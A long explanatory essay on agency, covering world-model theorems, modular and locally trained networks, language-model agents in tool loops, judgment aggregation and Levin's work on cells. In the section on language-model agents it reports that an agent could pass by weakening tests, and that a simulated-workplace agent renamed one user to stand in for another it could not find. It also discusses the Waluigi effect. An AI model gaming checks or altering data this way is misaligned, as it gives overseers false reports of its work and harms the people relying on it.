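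The theorem also takes the agent's utility as given. An agent whose utility depends on the room must have learned how the sensor and the room are related, while one whose utility depends only on the reading need only have learned what affects the reading. So a causal model can help an agent pass the thermostat test, but it doesn't give the agent the kind of goal it needs to pass.

### General agents and world models

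The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent doesn't need a model, because "the world is its own best model". Richens, Abel and colleagues argue against this in *General agents contain world models* (2025), for agents that can achieve many different goals. Unlike in the 2024 theorem, the agent's actions affect its environment. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that each state can be reached from every other, and that the probability of an action leading from one state to another doesn't change over time. The agent observes the state fully and is given a goal, such as reaching several states in a particular order.

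Let $P$ be the probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. Suppose the agent's chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible for every goal with up to $n$ steps. The theorem says that an observer who knows only how the agent would act, given each goal, can work out an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

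The method is to give the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticking door 70% of the time. The observer asks the robot to push the door ten times and achieve either "at most $r$ openings" or "more than $r$", whichever it prefers. With $r = 6$, an optimal robot chooses "more than 6", which has a 65% chance of success. With $r = 7$, it chooses "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. From this switch, the observer can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten, even if the robot contains nothing an engineer would recognise as a model of a door.

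The bound is looser than this example suggests. With $n = 101$, a failure rate of 10% and a true probability of 0.5, the estimate could be wrong by about 0.07. If the true probability is 0.01, the error could be about 0.015, larger than the probability. The agent may therefore know almost nothing about rare events. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

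A second theorem shows that an agent with only immediate goals doesn't need a world model. An agent choosing between two buttons should press the first whether they work 90% and 20% of the time or 60% and 50%, so its choice reveals neither probability. The thermostat isn't a counterexample to the main theorem, because it has a single goal. Brooks may be right about beetles while Richens and colleagues are right about agents that can carry out almost any instruction.

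Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses one for planning. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the whole state of its environment, which is a more serious limitation for the thermostat test because a sensor's reading then can't differ from the world's actual state. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent that sees only part of its environment would have to learn. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to such agents. Either way, the theorem concerns what the agent must know to achieve goals that someone else supplies.

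### Goals that survive a change of concepts

Constantin's essay *Why I am not an AI doomer* sets a higher standard for agency. She argued that, besides a world model, an agent needs causal reasoning about the effects of its actions and goals that survive a change in its concepts. She doubted that the AI methods of 2023 would provide any of these.

Commenters on LessWrong questioned each part. One doubted that humans are born with a sense of causation, given how often people confuse it with correlation. Others replied that having this sense is different from understanding an abstract definition of causation. People can catch a ball without knowing how to solve the equations for its flight, and nobody thinks that swaying trees cause the wind. Still, people make causal mistakes, as when a baseball player keeps wearing odd socks because he once played well in them.

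Another commenter suggested that AI systems could learn causation from video games, where they can act and see what happens. Richens and Everitt's theorem supports Constantin's claim that a robust agent needs a causal model, at least under its assumptions, but it gives no reason to think that training can't produce one. Richens and Everitt do warn that an agent can't learn causal relations that its training data leave undetermined. Games would help because the player's own actions are interventions.

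People also disagreed about whether a model that doesn't usually act as an agent would become one when a prompt required it. One person replied that the model might fail at the task instead. Another predicted that nobody could tell from a network's weights whether it had a world model. Richens and colleagues partly answer this with a method that examines behaviour instead of weights, but they have so far applied it only in small, fully visible environments.

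The thermostat shows why it matters whether a goal survives a change of concepts. If a technician replaces its sensor with one that reads in Fahrenheit but leaves the target at 20, the thermostat will let the room cool to 20°F, about −7°C. Its readings are accurate and its rule hasn't changed, but 20 now means a different temperature. A person who moves from the United States to France sets the dial to 20 instead of 68, because they know that 20°C and 68°F are the same temperature.

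Constantin made a similar point about chess programs. A program trained on one description of the board generally can't use what it learned with a different one. A commenter replied that engineers can easily connect a chess program to a vision network and have it play from pictures. They can, but another commenter noted that this also requires code to convert the network's output into a format the chess program can use. The engineer who writes that code supplies the knowledge that the picture and the list of coordinates describe the same board.

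## Do networks built from narrowly trained modules act as one agent?

Suppose an engineer joins a vision network to a chess engine, as one LessWrong commenter suggested, and adds a robot arm so that the system can play on a wooden board. The vision network labels every square in a photograph, for example as "white knight" or "empty", and its training rewarded only correct labels. Code turns the labels into a list of pieces and coordinates. The engine searches possible moves and picks the one it rates highest, and the arm makes that move.

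The vision network supplies perception and the engine supplies the objective, but people disagree about whether the engine has a goal. A forum post, *Chess bots do not have goals*, points out that a trained chess program gets no reward for winning. It doesn't set traps for weak players, look for more games to win or react when its opponent makes an illegal move. The post accepts that "trying to win" predicts the program's choices among legal moves very well. But many different goals would predict the same choices, and training on legal moves doesn't favour one that extends to the rest of the world. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from AI, replied that chess programs are safe because they have so few possible outputs, not because they pursue no goal. On the behavioural definition, the employee is right that they pursue a goal, for the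 same reason that winning is the goal of Searle's chess room, though the post is right that this goal covers only the game.

Joining the parts adds no objective, but it changes what success depends on. The engine alone chooses moves for whatever list of pieces it receives, whereas the joined system has to win on a real board. If a child moves a pawn between turns, the next photograph shows the pawn in its new place and the engine plans from there, which it could not do without the camera. The system still fails the equivalent of the candle test, because if someone holds a picture of another position in front of the camera, it plays that position instead.

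### Pipelines, arbiters and joint training

The chess system is a fixed pipeline. Engineers train each module separately, and each module passes its output to the next, so small errors accumulate. If the vision network labels 99.9% of squares correctly and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right in about 94% of photographs. The chance of no errors in a game with 40 photographs is about 8%. When glare makes the black queen look like an empty square, the engine chooses its move as if the queen were gone. The engineer can add a check that each position follows from the last by a legal move. This would catch the missing queen, but it would also reject the position after the child moved the pawn.

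Other systems have an arbiter, a component that decides which module gets control. A robot vacuum cleaner might have one module for cleaning and another for returning to its charger, with a rule that charging takes over when the battery falls below 20%. Together they can clean a large flat over several days, which neither could do alone. The robot's behaviour depends on the rule as well as the modules. Suppose that each module instead reports how much it could achieve, and the arbiter picks the larger number. Thirty grams of dust would beat a 20% gain in charge, but the same dust measured in ounces would count as about 1, and charging would win. The arbiter needs a common scale, which the auctions of Chang and colleagues provided by valuing every action in terms of future reward.

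Joint training adjusts each module according to the results of the whole system. Suppose the vision network misreads 1% of pawns and 1% of queens, and further training could halve one of these rates but not both. With 16 pawns and two queens on the board, improving on pawns would prevent 0.08 errors per photograph, compared with 0.01 for queens. A network trained to label squares should therefore improve on pawns. But if misreading a pawn lowers the chance of winning by 1 percentage point and misreading a queen lowers it by 20, the improvement on queens is worth 0.2 points, compared with 0.08 for pawns. Training on the results of games would therefore favour queens, even though the vision network still receives only pictures.

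### Mixtures of experts

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton combined an arbiter with joint training in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991). Several networks, called experts, receive the same input, and a gating network decides how much each one counts. If expert $i$ outputs $o_i$ and the gating network gives it a score $s_i$, the output of the whole is

$$y = \sum_i g_i\, o_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

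The gates $g_i$ are positive and add up to 1, so they can also serve as the probabilities of choosing each expert.

Suppose the correct output is 5, two experts output 4 and 3, and each has a gate of 0.5. The blended output is 3.5. If training simply reduced the squared error of the blend, it would push both experts upwards by the same amount, and each would learn to make up for the other's mistakes. Jacobs and colleagues wanted the experts to specialise, so they used a different loss:

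$$E = -\ln \sum_i g_i\, e^{-\frac12 (d-o_i)^2},$$

where $d$ is the correct output. The gradient of this loss gives each expert a share of responsibility,

$$h_i = \frac{g_i\, e^{-\frac12 (d-o_i)^2}}{\sum_j g_j\, e^{-\frac12 (d-o_j)^2}} .$$

Here the better expert gets a share of 0.82 and the other gets 0.18. Each expert moves towards the correct output in proportion to the product of its error and its share. This product is 0.82 for the better expert and 0.36 for the other. The gating scores change in proportion to $h_i - g_i$, so the better expert's score rises by 0.32 times the learning rate and the other's falls by the same amount. On the next similar input, the better expert will have more weight in the output and learn more from it.

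Such mixtures learned to tell four vowels apart as accurately as ordinary networks did, in about half as many passes through the data. "Local" in the title means that each expert handles a region of the possible inputs, not that it has a local objective, since its share depends on how well the others did. Many large language models now contain similar layers, where a gate sends each piece of text to a few experts. Joint training optimises the experts for one objective, but that objective can be passive, such as naming a vowel.

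### Layers with losses of their own

Researchers have also tried the opposite of joint training inside a single network, by giving each layer or group of layers its own loss and blocking error signals between them. Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019), in *Putting An End to End-to-End*, called their version Greedy InfoMax. It cuts an image into overlapping patches, and each module turns every patch into a list of numbers. From the numbers for one patch, the module has to identify which of 17 candidates is a patch further down the same image. The other 16 are random samples. If $f$ is the score that it gives a candidate, its loss is

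$$-\ln \frac{f(\text{correct})}{\sum f(\text{all candidates})} .$$

Scoring all 17 candidates equally gives a loss of $\ln 17$, or about 2.8. If the correct candidate scores 16 times as high as each of the others, the loss is about 0.7. To get a low loss, a module has to keep information that neighbouring patches share, such as which object they show.

For comparison, Löwe and colleagues trained similar networks end to end, with error signals passing through all the layers. They also used both methods to train networks to predict the correct labels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in classifying images, speech sounds (phones) and speakers.

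| Task | Matching patches: separate modules | Matching patches: end to end | Labels: separate modules | Labels: end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 81.9 | 80.5 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Phones | 62.5 | 64.9 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
| Speakers | 99.4 | 99.6 | 98.7 | 98.9 |

The separate modules' lead on images is smaller than the variation between end-to-end runs, so it probably means little. The choice of training loss made a clearer difference on images. With patch matching, separate modules did about as well as end-to-end training, but separate modules trained on labels did worse, perhaps because an early module trained to predict the label discards details that later modules could have used. Even with patch matching, a final classifier trained on labels, rather than the modules, determined what the network was for. Each module also used backpropagation internally.

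Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm of 2022 goes further and gives every layer its own loss. As *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) explains, it replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. One pass uses good data, such as an image with its correct label, and the other uses bad data, such as the same image with a wrong label. Each layer learns to make its "goodness", the sum of its squared outputs, high for good data and low for bad. With goodness $G^+$ on good data, $G^-$ on bad data and a threshold $\theta$, the loss is

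$$-\ln \sigma(G^+ - \theta) - \ln \sigma(\theta - G^-), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Suppose a layer with a threshold of 3 outputs (1, 2) for good data and (1, 1) for bad data. Its goodness is 5 for the good data and 2 for the bad, and its loss is about 0.44. The layer needs no signal from later layers, but it still gets information about the task because the label is included with the input.

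*Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes the result of Forward-Forward training as a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each, rather than one deep network. According to *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026), Hinton's original version got about 59% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, which was about 35 percentage points below convolutional networks trained with backpropagation. Part of that gap came from the convolutional design, which suits images. Later variants have reached 90.62%, still below backpropagation.

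In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) propose two reasons for the gap. When all layers learn at once, each change in one layer alters the inputs to the next, so the best weights for the next layer keep changing. They prove that, while the weights stay close to their starting values, the average loss falls quickly to within a certain distance of its minimum. The proof gives only an upper limit on that distance, but their experiments show a similar plateau. They also argue that deeper layers come to represent all inputs in nearly the same way, so the layers after them have little information for telling inputs apart. Backpropagation avoids this because its error signals differ between inputs at every depth.

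### Local losses in language models

Until 2026, most successes with local losses were in image classification. Two recent studies tested local losses on language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word).

In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) divided models of 125 million and 400 million parameters into two or four blocks and trained each block to predict the next token through its own temporary output layer. With the simplest output layers, the smaller model's loss was higher than with end-to-end training, by 0.046 with two blocks and 0.132 with four. A difference of 0.132 means about 14% higher perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In the four-block models, the first block predicted almost as well as the whole network. Each block learned to predict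 the next token itself instead of preparing useful features for the blocks after it, which Moon and colleagues call "representation myopia".

Making the first block also predict the token after next helped, probably because the block then kept information that later blocks could use. Adding this task to every block except the last gave worse results than not using it at all. The best four-block version of the larger model had about 6% higher perplexity than the end-to-end model. Each configuration was run only once, and the smallest differences are close to the variation expected between runs.

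Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, let some information back from the last module. A language model's readout is a table of weights that turns its final internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. In earlier methods, each module learned a private readout. In SOLO, each module uses a copy of the last module's readout from the previous training step, which it can't change. No error signals pass between modules, but all of them have to express their predictions in the same form. The perplexities on a standard set of Wikipedia articles were:

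| Parameters | End to end | SOLO, two modules | SOLO, four modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 28.04 | 29.05 | 31.19 |
| 1.3 billion | 21.61 | 22.29 | 23.59 |
| 2 billion | 20.93 | 21.57 | 22.21 |

On six other language tasks, SOLO's average accuracy was within one percentage point of the end-to-end models. At 1.3 billion parameters with two modules, private readouts gave a perplexity of 22.73, so sharing a readout closed about 40% of the remaining gap. Yin and colleagues also gave each module of a small model a differently rotated version of the same trained readout. Perplexity rose by up to 13.3, even though each version contained the same information. A common form of output seems to matter in itself, as a common scale does for an arbiter. These models are small by current standards, so the results don't show that local losses would work for the largest models.

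Making a network wider can also make up for some of the missing coordination. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, trained image networks one layer at a time, fixing each layer before starting the next. The objective was to give two altered versions of the same image similar representations. Narrow networks did much worse this way than with end-to-end training. But the widest four-layer network classified images more accurately with layer-by-layer training in all three runs. In one run, the end-to-end network's accuracy peaked at 77.4% and fell to 75.4% by the end, while the layer-by-layer network reached 78.3% and stayed near it.

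End-to-end training still reached a lower loss, but it classified less accurately because the loss was an imperfect measure of classification accuracy. Mansur and Zylberberg suggest that brains may be wide and shallow because such networks can learn well from local signals. That is possible, but four layers of an image network are weak evidence about brains. All the networks in these studies only classify or predict, so they show that parts with their own losses can jointly compute something useful, but not whether such parts could control behaviour.

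### Identical units that each see one input

In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha (2021) built agents for control tasks from many copies of one small network, which they called sensory neurons. Each copy received one sensor reading, or one small patch of a screen, together with the agent's previous action. It received no information about which sensor it was connected to, so it had to infer this from how its reading changed after each action.

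Every unit sends out two messages, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. A mechanism called attention compares each key with a set of fixed queries $q$ and adds up the values accordingly. In the simplest version, leaving out scaling and the learned transformations, each query contributes

$$m = \sum_i \tanh(q \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

to a summary of the whole scene, and a further network turns this summary into an action. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the agent can cope when an experimenter swaps the connections between sensors and units.

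In one task, the agent had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart using five sensor readings. An ordinary network averaged 593 points with the readings in their usual order and 38 when Tang and Ha shuffled them. The agent with sensory units averaged 472 with the usual order and 471 with the shuffled one. It averaged 461 when they added five channels of pure noise. When controlling a simulated four-legged robot, the agent with sensory units scored 2,576 with shuffled sensors. An ordinary network scored 2,700 with the sensors in order and 232 with them shuffled.

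The units needed time to identify their inputs. When the inputs were reshuffled every 25 steps, the robot still scored 2,053, but an agent playing Pong lost almost every point. With reshuffling every 500 steps, the Pong agent won by 18 points on average, compared with a perfect 21 without reshuffling.

These agents recover from an unusual disturbance although each unit sees only a fragment of the scene. Only the units' information is local, however, because in every case the goal came from training on the behaviour of a complete agent. For the pole and the robot, Tang and Ha used an evolution strategy, which tries many slightly different sets of weights and moves towards those that score best on the task. Each update required 4,096 attempts, 16 for each of 256 sets of weights. All the units shared the same weights, so the method did not have to divide credit for the score between them. The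 Pong agent learned by copying the choices of an ordinary network that could already play.

### A language model in a loop

A modern AI agent usually consists of a language model, a memory, a set of tools and a program that connects them. Suppose a user asks such an agent to fix a software bug. The model writes a command to run the tests, and the program runs it and adds the resulting error message to the model's next input. The model then writes a correction and runs the tests again. If they still fail, it tries a different one. If a colleague accidentally undoes the correction, the next test fails and the agent can restore it. The agent as a whole therefore shows both persistence and plasticity. Without the results of its commands, the model would have no information about whether a correction had worked, and without a memory of earlier attempts, it might keep repeating the same failed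 one.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Why I am not an AI doomer*, the commenter who compared specialised models to pieces of a brain also compared them to the book, the operator or the desk in the Chinese Room. The commenter attributed agency to "emergent simulacra", the characters that a language model can play. The software agent resembles the room in that its recovery depends on all its parts, but we can observe this recovery without deciding whether the model is playing a character.

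The agent's goal arises from more than next-token prediction. Three things shape its behaviour, and a simple example can separate them. Suppose that in the training text, people who meet a certain error message try the wrong correction 60% of the time and the right one 40%.

**Prediction training** lowers $-\ln p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far})$. This loss depends on what people wrote, not on whether it worked, so a perfect predictor would give the wrong correction a probability of 60%. Predicting the next token is a local objective for the model as a component of the agent, but it is a global objective inside the model because it depends on the output of the whole network. Prediction training gives the model much of what an agent needs, such as knowledge of software and examples of people making plans, but no preference for corrections that work.

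**The prompt** changes the text the predictor continues. If it describes an expert at work, and experts choose the right correction 70% of the time, the same predictor should now choose it 70% of the time. The prompt also supplies the particular goal, so a different prompt could set the agent the goal of adding an error instead of removing one, even with the same weights.

In **reinforcement learning**, developers let the model attempt tasks whose results a program can check, then change its weights to raise the probability of the tokens it produced in successful attempts. The simplest form of this is Williams's rule with tokens as the actions. If only the right correction passes the tests, its probability can approach 100%, however often people got it wrong. Developers also use people's ratings of answers as rewards.

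In a LessWrong dispute about whether a prompt can turn a model into an agent, one participant pointed out that ChatGPT already behaved somewhat like an agent when people asked it to make plans. That is consistent with prediction and prompting contributing to agent-like behaviour, but developers now also train models directly on long tasks with tools. Current agents are therefore poor evidence that purely local training produces goals. Their training is closer to joint training, except that only the language model learns from the whole system's results.

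Training a system on results doesn't ensure that its goal concerns the world rather than the measurement. If the reward depends on passing the tests, an agent can earn as much by weakening the tests as by repairing the software, just as a candle beside a thermostat can switch off the heating in a cold room. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) mentions an agent in a simulated workplace that could not find a particular user, so it renamed another user to match and continued with its task.

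### Can the system be more of an agent than its parts?

Miehling and colleagues argue that researchers focus too much on individual models and so underestimate what systems built from them can do. They define "functional agency" by three conditions: the system uses information from its environment to generate actions directed at an objective, it represents how actions relate to outcomes, and it adapts when that relationship changes, in a way that maintains or improves its performance.

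Each condition for functional agency comes in degrees. On this account, a thermostat has no functional agency because it has neither an outcome model nor the ability to adapt. The account also holds that a language model captures correlations and adapts to its context, but lacks a model of what its interventions would cause. People can also imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently, and can change the way they learn.

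The third condition, adaptation, separates this section's examples quite well. Suppose the chess system's arm slips out of alignment and puts every piece one square too far to the left. The camera reads the resulting position correctly and the engine plans a good reply, but the arm misplaces that piece too, because the system never learns to aim one square to the right. Tang and Ha report that their agents adapt when an experimenter shuffles their sensors but can't cope when someone shuffles their actions. These systems are goal-directed in the behavioural sense but fail the test of adaptation. A software agent can do better, because if someone renames one of its tools, the old command produces an error message and the agent can look up the new name and carry on.

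Miehling and colleagues claim that a system can have a high level of functional agency even if its components don't. Tools and memory let a model try an action and observe the result, which a model that only reads text can't do. The researchers suggest that a system could develop causal reasoning by reducing errors in its predictions of these results, and that several models could correct one another's confidence by exchanging estimates. The software agent supports the modest part of this claim, because the model could not adapt to the renamed tool without the loop. The rest is a proposal, since their paper reports no experiments, and they say these gains would not be automatic.

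The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* argues from the history of computer vision that joining modules for perception, planning and action won't reliably produce robust goal-directed behaviour. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that the visual system is arranged in stages, with cells that respond to edges feeding into cells that respond to more complex patterns. Computer scientists then worked on separate tasks, such as finding edges and inferring shape from shading, and hoped to combine the solutions into a machine that could see. For decades, the resulting systems failed when the lighting changed or something partly hid an object. The essay suggests that identifying the modules of an agent may be easier than understanding how several competing objectives work together.

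The comparison counts against fixed pipelines more than against modular systems in general. Machine vision improved greatly after 2012, when researchers began to train deep networks end to end to recognise objects in large sets of photographs. These networks still had stages, and their early layers responded to edges, but training adjusted each stage to suit the final task. Reinforcement learning on the results of long tasks similarly adjusts language models with tools to suit those tasks. The Transmitter's example of their weakness was that nobody could yet trust such an agent to submit a grant proposal through a government website, but agents have advanced a good deal since then.

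The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by agency. For Miehling and colleagues, an agent must find its own means to a goal, though someone else may have set the goal. The essay's example of an agent is a mouse that raids a pantry day after day, balances food against danger and changes its goals as circumstances require. A software agent that gets its task from a prompt can have the first kind of agency but little of the second.

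## What does the whole pursue when its parts already have goals?

Unlike neurons or wheel units, judges on a court, owners of a company and AI agents in a team already have goals, which often conflict. The puzzle is therefore which of these goals, if any, the whole will pursue, rather than how a whole can have a goal when its parts have none.

A whole can inherit a goal that its parts share, as a rowing crew does when every rower wants to win. It can also settle on a compromise, as when one person wants a room at 18°C, another wants 22°C, and they set the thermostat to 20°C. A whole can also end up with something that no member wants. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish choices can leave everyone worse off, but even members who vote honestly and reason correctly can produce a decision that all of them oppose.

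### Three judges and a contract

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a court that must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour would have breached such a contract.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
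| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant is liable if and only if p and q are both true. Each judge's views are consistent, but a majority accepts p, a majority accepts q, and a majority rejects "p and q". The defendant therefore goes free if the judges vote directly on liability, but is liable if they vote on p and q separately and draw the conclusion from the results. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

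They also describe three employees who own a company and have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee thinks a different condition is not met, so all three oppose the purchase. But two of the three think each condition is met, so if they vote on the conditions separately, the company will buy the device. If the supplier then goes bankrupt and the manager, bound by the decision, looks for another, the company will be pursuing something that all its owners oppose.

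List and Pettit proved that other voting rules have the same problem. Suppose a group must accept each proposition or its negation, but not both, and must accept whatever follows from its other judgments. No voting rule can guarantee this if it works for every combination of rational individual judgments and treats all members alike and all propositions alike.

The judges' table is enough to prove this for three members. Two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both p and q". A rule that treats all members alike and all propositions alike must therefore give these three propositions the same verdict. If it accepts all three, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it must accept "p and q", which implies p, even though it has rejected p.

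A group can avoid the problem only by giving something up. It can let one member decide, or vote on the premises and ignore members' views on the conclusion. It can also require more than a two-thirds majority for each of these three propositions, but for three judges that means unanimity, and this court would then decide nothing. Majority voting works if the members happen to line up from left to right so that the supporters of each proposition are all on one side. The group's judgments then match those of the member in the middle.

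List and Pettit conclude that a group must sometimes overrule its members on a particular question to pursue its purposes consistently. For example, a political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, it has to take the earlier votes into account, even if most members oppose the cuts. In *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that such a group can be an agent in its own right. *Collective Wisdom* adds that a group agent needs an organised way of forming judgments, such as a voting procedure, which a random crowd of pedestrians lacks.

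The argument shows that we can't always work out a group's judgment on a question from its members' judgments on that question alone. But the group still depends on its members. The employees' votes on the three conditions, together with the rule for combining them, fully determine what the company does, and the employees could change that rule at any time.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

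A group can also lack a coherent goal even when each member has one. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet discovered that majority preferences can form a cycle. This could happen in a robot vacuum cleaner if three modules voted on which room to clean, with one trying to save battery power, one seeking dirt and one avoiding noise.

| Module | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
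|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | Kitchen | Hall | Bedroom |
| Dirt | Hall | Bedroom | Kitchen |
| Noise | Bedroom | Kitchen | Hall |

Two of the three modules prefer the kitchen to the hall, two prefer the hall to the bedroom, and two prefer the bedroom to the kitchen. If the robot holds a new vote whenever it enters a room, it will go from the kitchen to the bedroom, then to the hall, then back to the kitchen, and keep repeating the cycle. Like the pair of units in which one copied and the other did the opposite, the robot has no stable state.

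An engineer could stop the cycle by having the modules compare two rooms first and then compare the winner with the third. But the room left until last would always win, so the engineer's choice of order would determine the result. Cycles may be uncommon. If every ranking were equally likely, they would occur in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), a sequel to List and Pettit's paper with the same main title, compares this cycle with the court's dilemma. Each illustrates a theorem that applies to more than majority voting. The cycle illustrates Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951. It shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can always produce a coherent ranking if it respects unanimous preferences, compares any two options using only the members' rankings of those two, and gives no member the power to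 dictate the result.

Rankings leave out how strongly each member prefers one option to another. If the modules instead scored each room out of ten and the robot added up the scores, the totals could not form a cycle. But the engineer would have to decide how much dirt is worth a given amount of battery power, and a module might change the result in its favour by exaggerating its scores.

### Agents as probability distributions

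In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) use this kind of addition to ask when several agents can form a larger one that benefits them all. The agents they have in mind are competing tendencies inside a neural network, such as a language model, but their mathematics applies more widely.

They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, on the idea that an agent expects the outcomes it favours. Agent $i$ gives outcome $o$ the probability $P_i(o)$, and its welfare if $o$ occurs is $\log P_i(o)$. They chose the logarithm because training a language model raises the log probability of the training text. To form the whole, they multiply each agent's log probabilities by a weight $\beta_i$, add them up and convert the totals back into probabilities:

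$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}.$$

The weights add up to 1, and $Z$ makes the probabilities do so too. This is a logarithmic pool. Agent $i$ gains from joining if its average welfare is higher under the pool than under its own distribution, so that

$$\Delta_i = \sum_o P(o)\log P_i(o) - \sum_o P_i(o)\log P_i(o)$$

is positive.

Suppose two parts of a person's mind influence their choice of dinner. Both strongly favour pasta, but one prefers soup to salad and the other prefers salad to soup. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool multiplies the two parts' probabilities for each dish and takes the square root, which gives 0.90 for pasta and 0.04 each for soup and salad. Dividing these by their sum, 0.98, gives the pooled probabilities. A linear pool averages the two parts' probabilities instead.

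| | First part | Second part | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.918 | 0.90 |
| Soup | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.041 | 0.05 |
| Salad | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.041 | 0.05 |
| Change in each part's welfare | | | +0.016 | −0.042 |

In the logarithmic pool, the first part's average welfare rises from −0.3751 to −0.3595. Soup becomes less likely than it was under the first part alone, but pasta becomes more likely than it was under either part alone, and the gain from pasta outweighs the loss from soup. The second part's welfare also rises, for the same reason.

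If pasta and soup were the only options, the two parts could not both gain. The pool's probability of pasta would lie between theirs, so both would gain only if the part with the lower probability of pasta preferred pasta and the part with the higher probability preferred soup. That is impossible, because in this model a part prefers whichever dish it considers likelier.

Lee and colleagues prove this for any two agents with different distributions over two outcomes. They also prove that a linear pool, which they liken to drawing lots for whose distribution to follow, can never benefit one member without harming another, however many outcomes there are. With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can benefit everyone, but some sets of agents are too incompatible for any choice of weights to do so. An agent can also gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses. For instance,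 a person might do well in an ambitious team while the part of them that wants to sleep does badly.

They apply the model to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to play a helpful character seems to make it easier to draw out a hostile one. They prove that if a helpful component gains weight, no other helpful component loses any, and the language model's overall behaviour barely changes, then some opposing component must also gain weight. This nearly follows from the assumptions, since something has to cancel the helpful component's extra influence. But developers train a model to be helpful to change its behaviour, so the theorem doesn't show that such training will strengthen a hostile component.

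The model can't identify the real parts of a network either. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome a nonzero probability can be divided into any number of different sub-agents, so the output alone doesn't show which of them, if any, exist in the network. They accept that their components don't have to correspond to particular circuits or characters.

The model also leaves out much of what matters for goals. It describes a single moment, includes no environment that responds to the agent's actions, and does not explain where the weights come from. Its agents neither bargain nor lie. More seriously, it treats expecting something as wanting it. Under the model, a forecaster who gives a flood a 90% chance would count as gaining from a pool that made the flood certain.

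### Cells that share signals

The biologist Michael Levin argues that living cells come to pursue larger goals by sharing signals. *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (Levin, 2019) describes each agent by its "cognitive light cone", the most distant events in space and time that it can measure and try to affect. A tick has a small cone. A dog has a larger one but can't care about what will happen several miles away in two weeks, whereas people can plan decades ahead.

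A single cell keeps its own chemistry within a safe range. Many cells have gap junctions, channels through which electrical and chemical signals pass directly into neighbouring cells. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* describes these connections as a regulated, partial fusion of cells. In Levin's view, connected cells can work towards goals that belong to a whole organ, such as growing a limb to the right size. He argues that these cells are as selfish as free-living cells but serve a larger self.

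Two thermostats show how sharing a signal can widen a goal. Each controls a heater in its own room and is set to 20°C. An engineer connects them so that each responds to the average of the two readings. If an open window then keeps the first room at 16°C even with its heater on full, the second thermostat will heat its own room past its original target to 24°C, which brings the average to 20°C. It still follows the same rule of heating until its input reaches 20°C, but that input now covers both rooms. If the engineer cuts the connection, the second room returns to 20°C and the first stays cold.

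Levin compares cancer to cutting this connection. When cells lose electrical contact with their neighbours, they treat the rest of the body as their environment and multiply as single-celled organisms do. Their goals also become shorter-term, changing from maintaining a body for decades to growing in a way that may kill it within a year.

Levin's evidence for organ-level goals comes from development and repair. When experimenters put a tadpole's eyes and jaws in the wrong places, these organs move along unusual paths and stop once they have formed a largely normal frog face. A tail grafted onto a salamander's side slowly turns into a limb. These tissues show persistence and plasticity, and the end they reach is a pattern spanning many cells.

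On cancer, Levin cites tadpole experiments, many from his own laboratory. Changing the voltage of certain cells made normal pigment cells invade other tissues, although the tadpoles had no genetic damage. In each animal, either all the pigment cells changed or none did. In other experiments, changing cells' voltage prevented human cancer genes from producing tumours. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* adds that electrical imaging can detect such cancers early, and more cautiously calls the changed pigment cells "melanoma-like".

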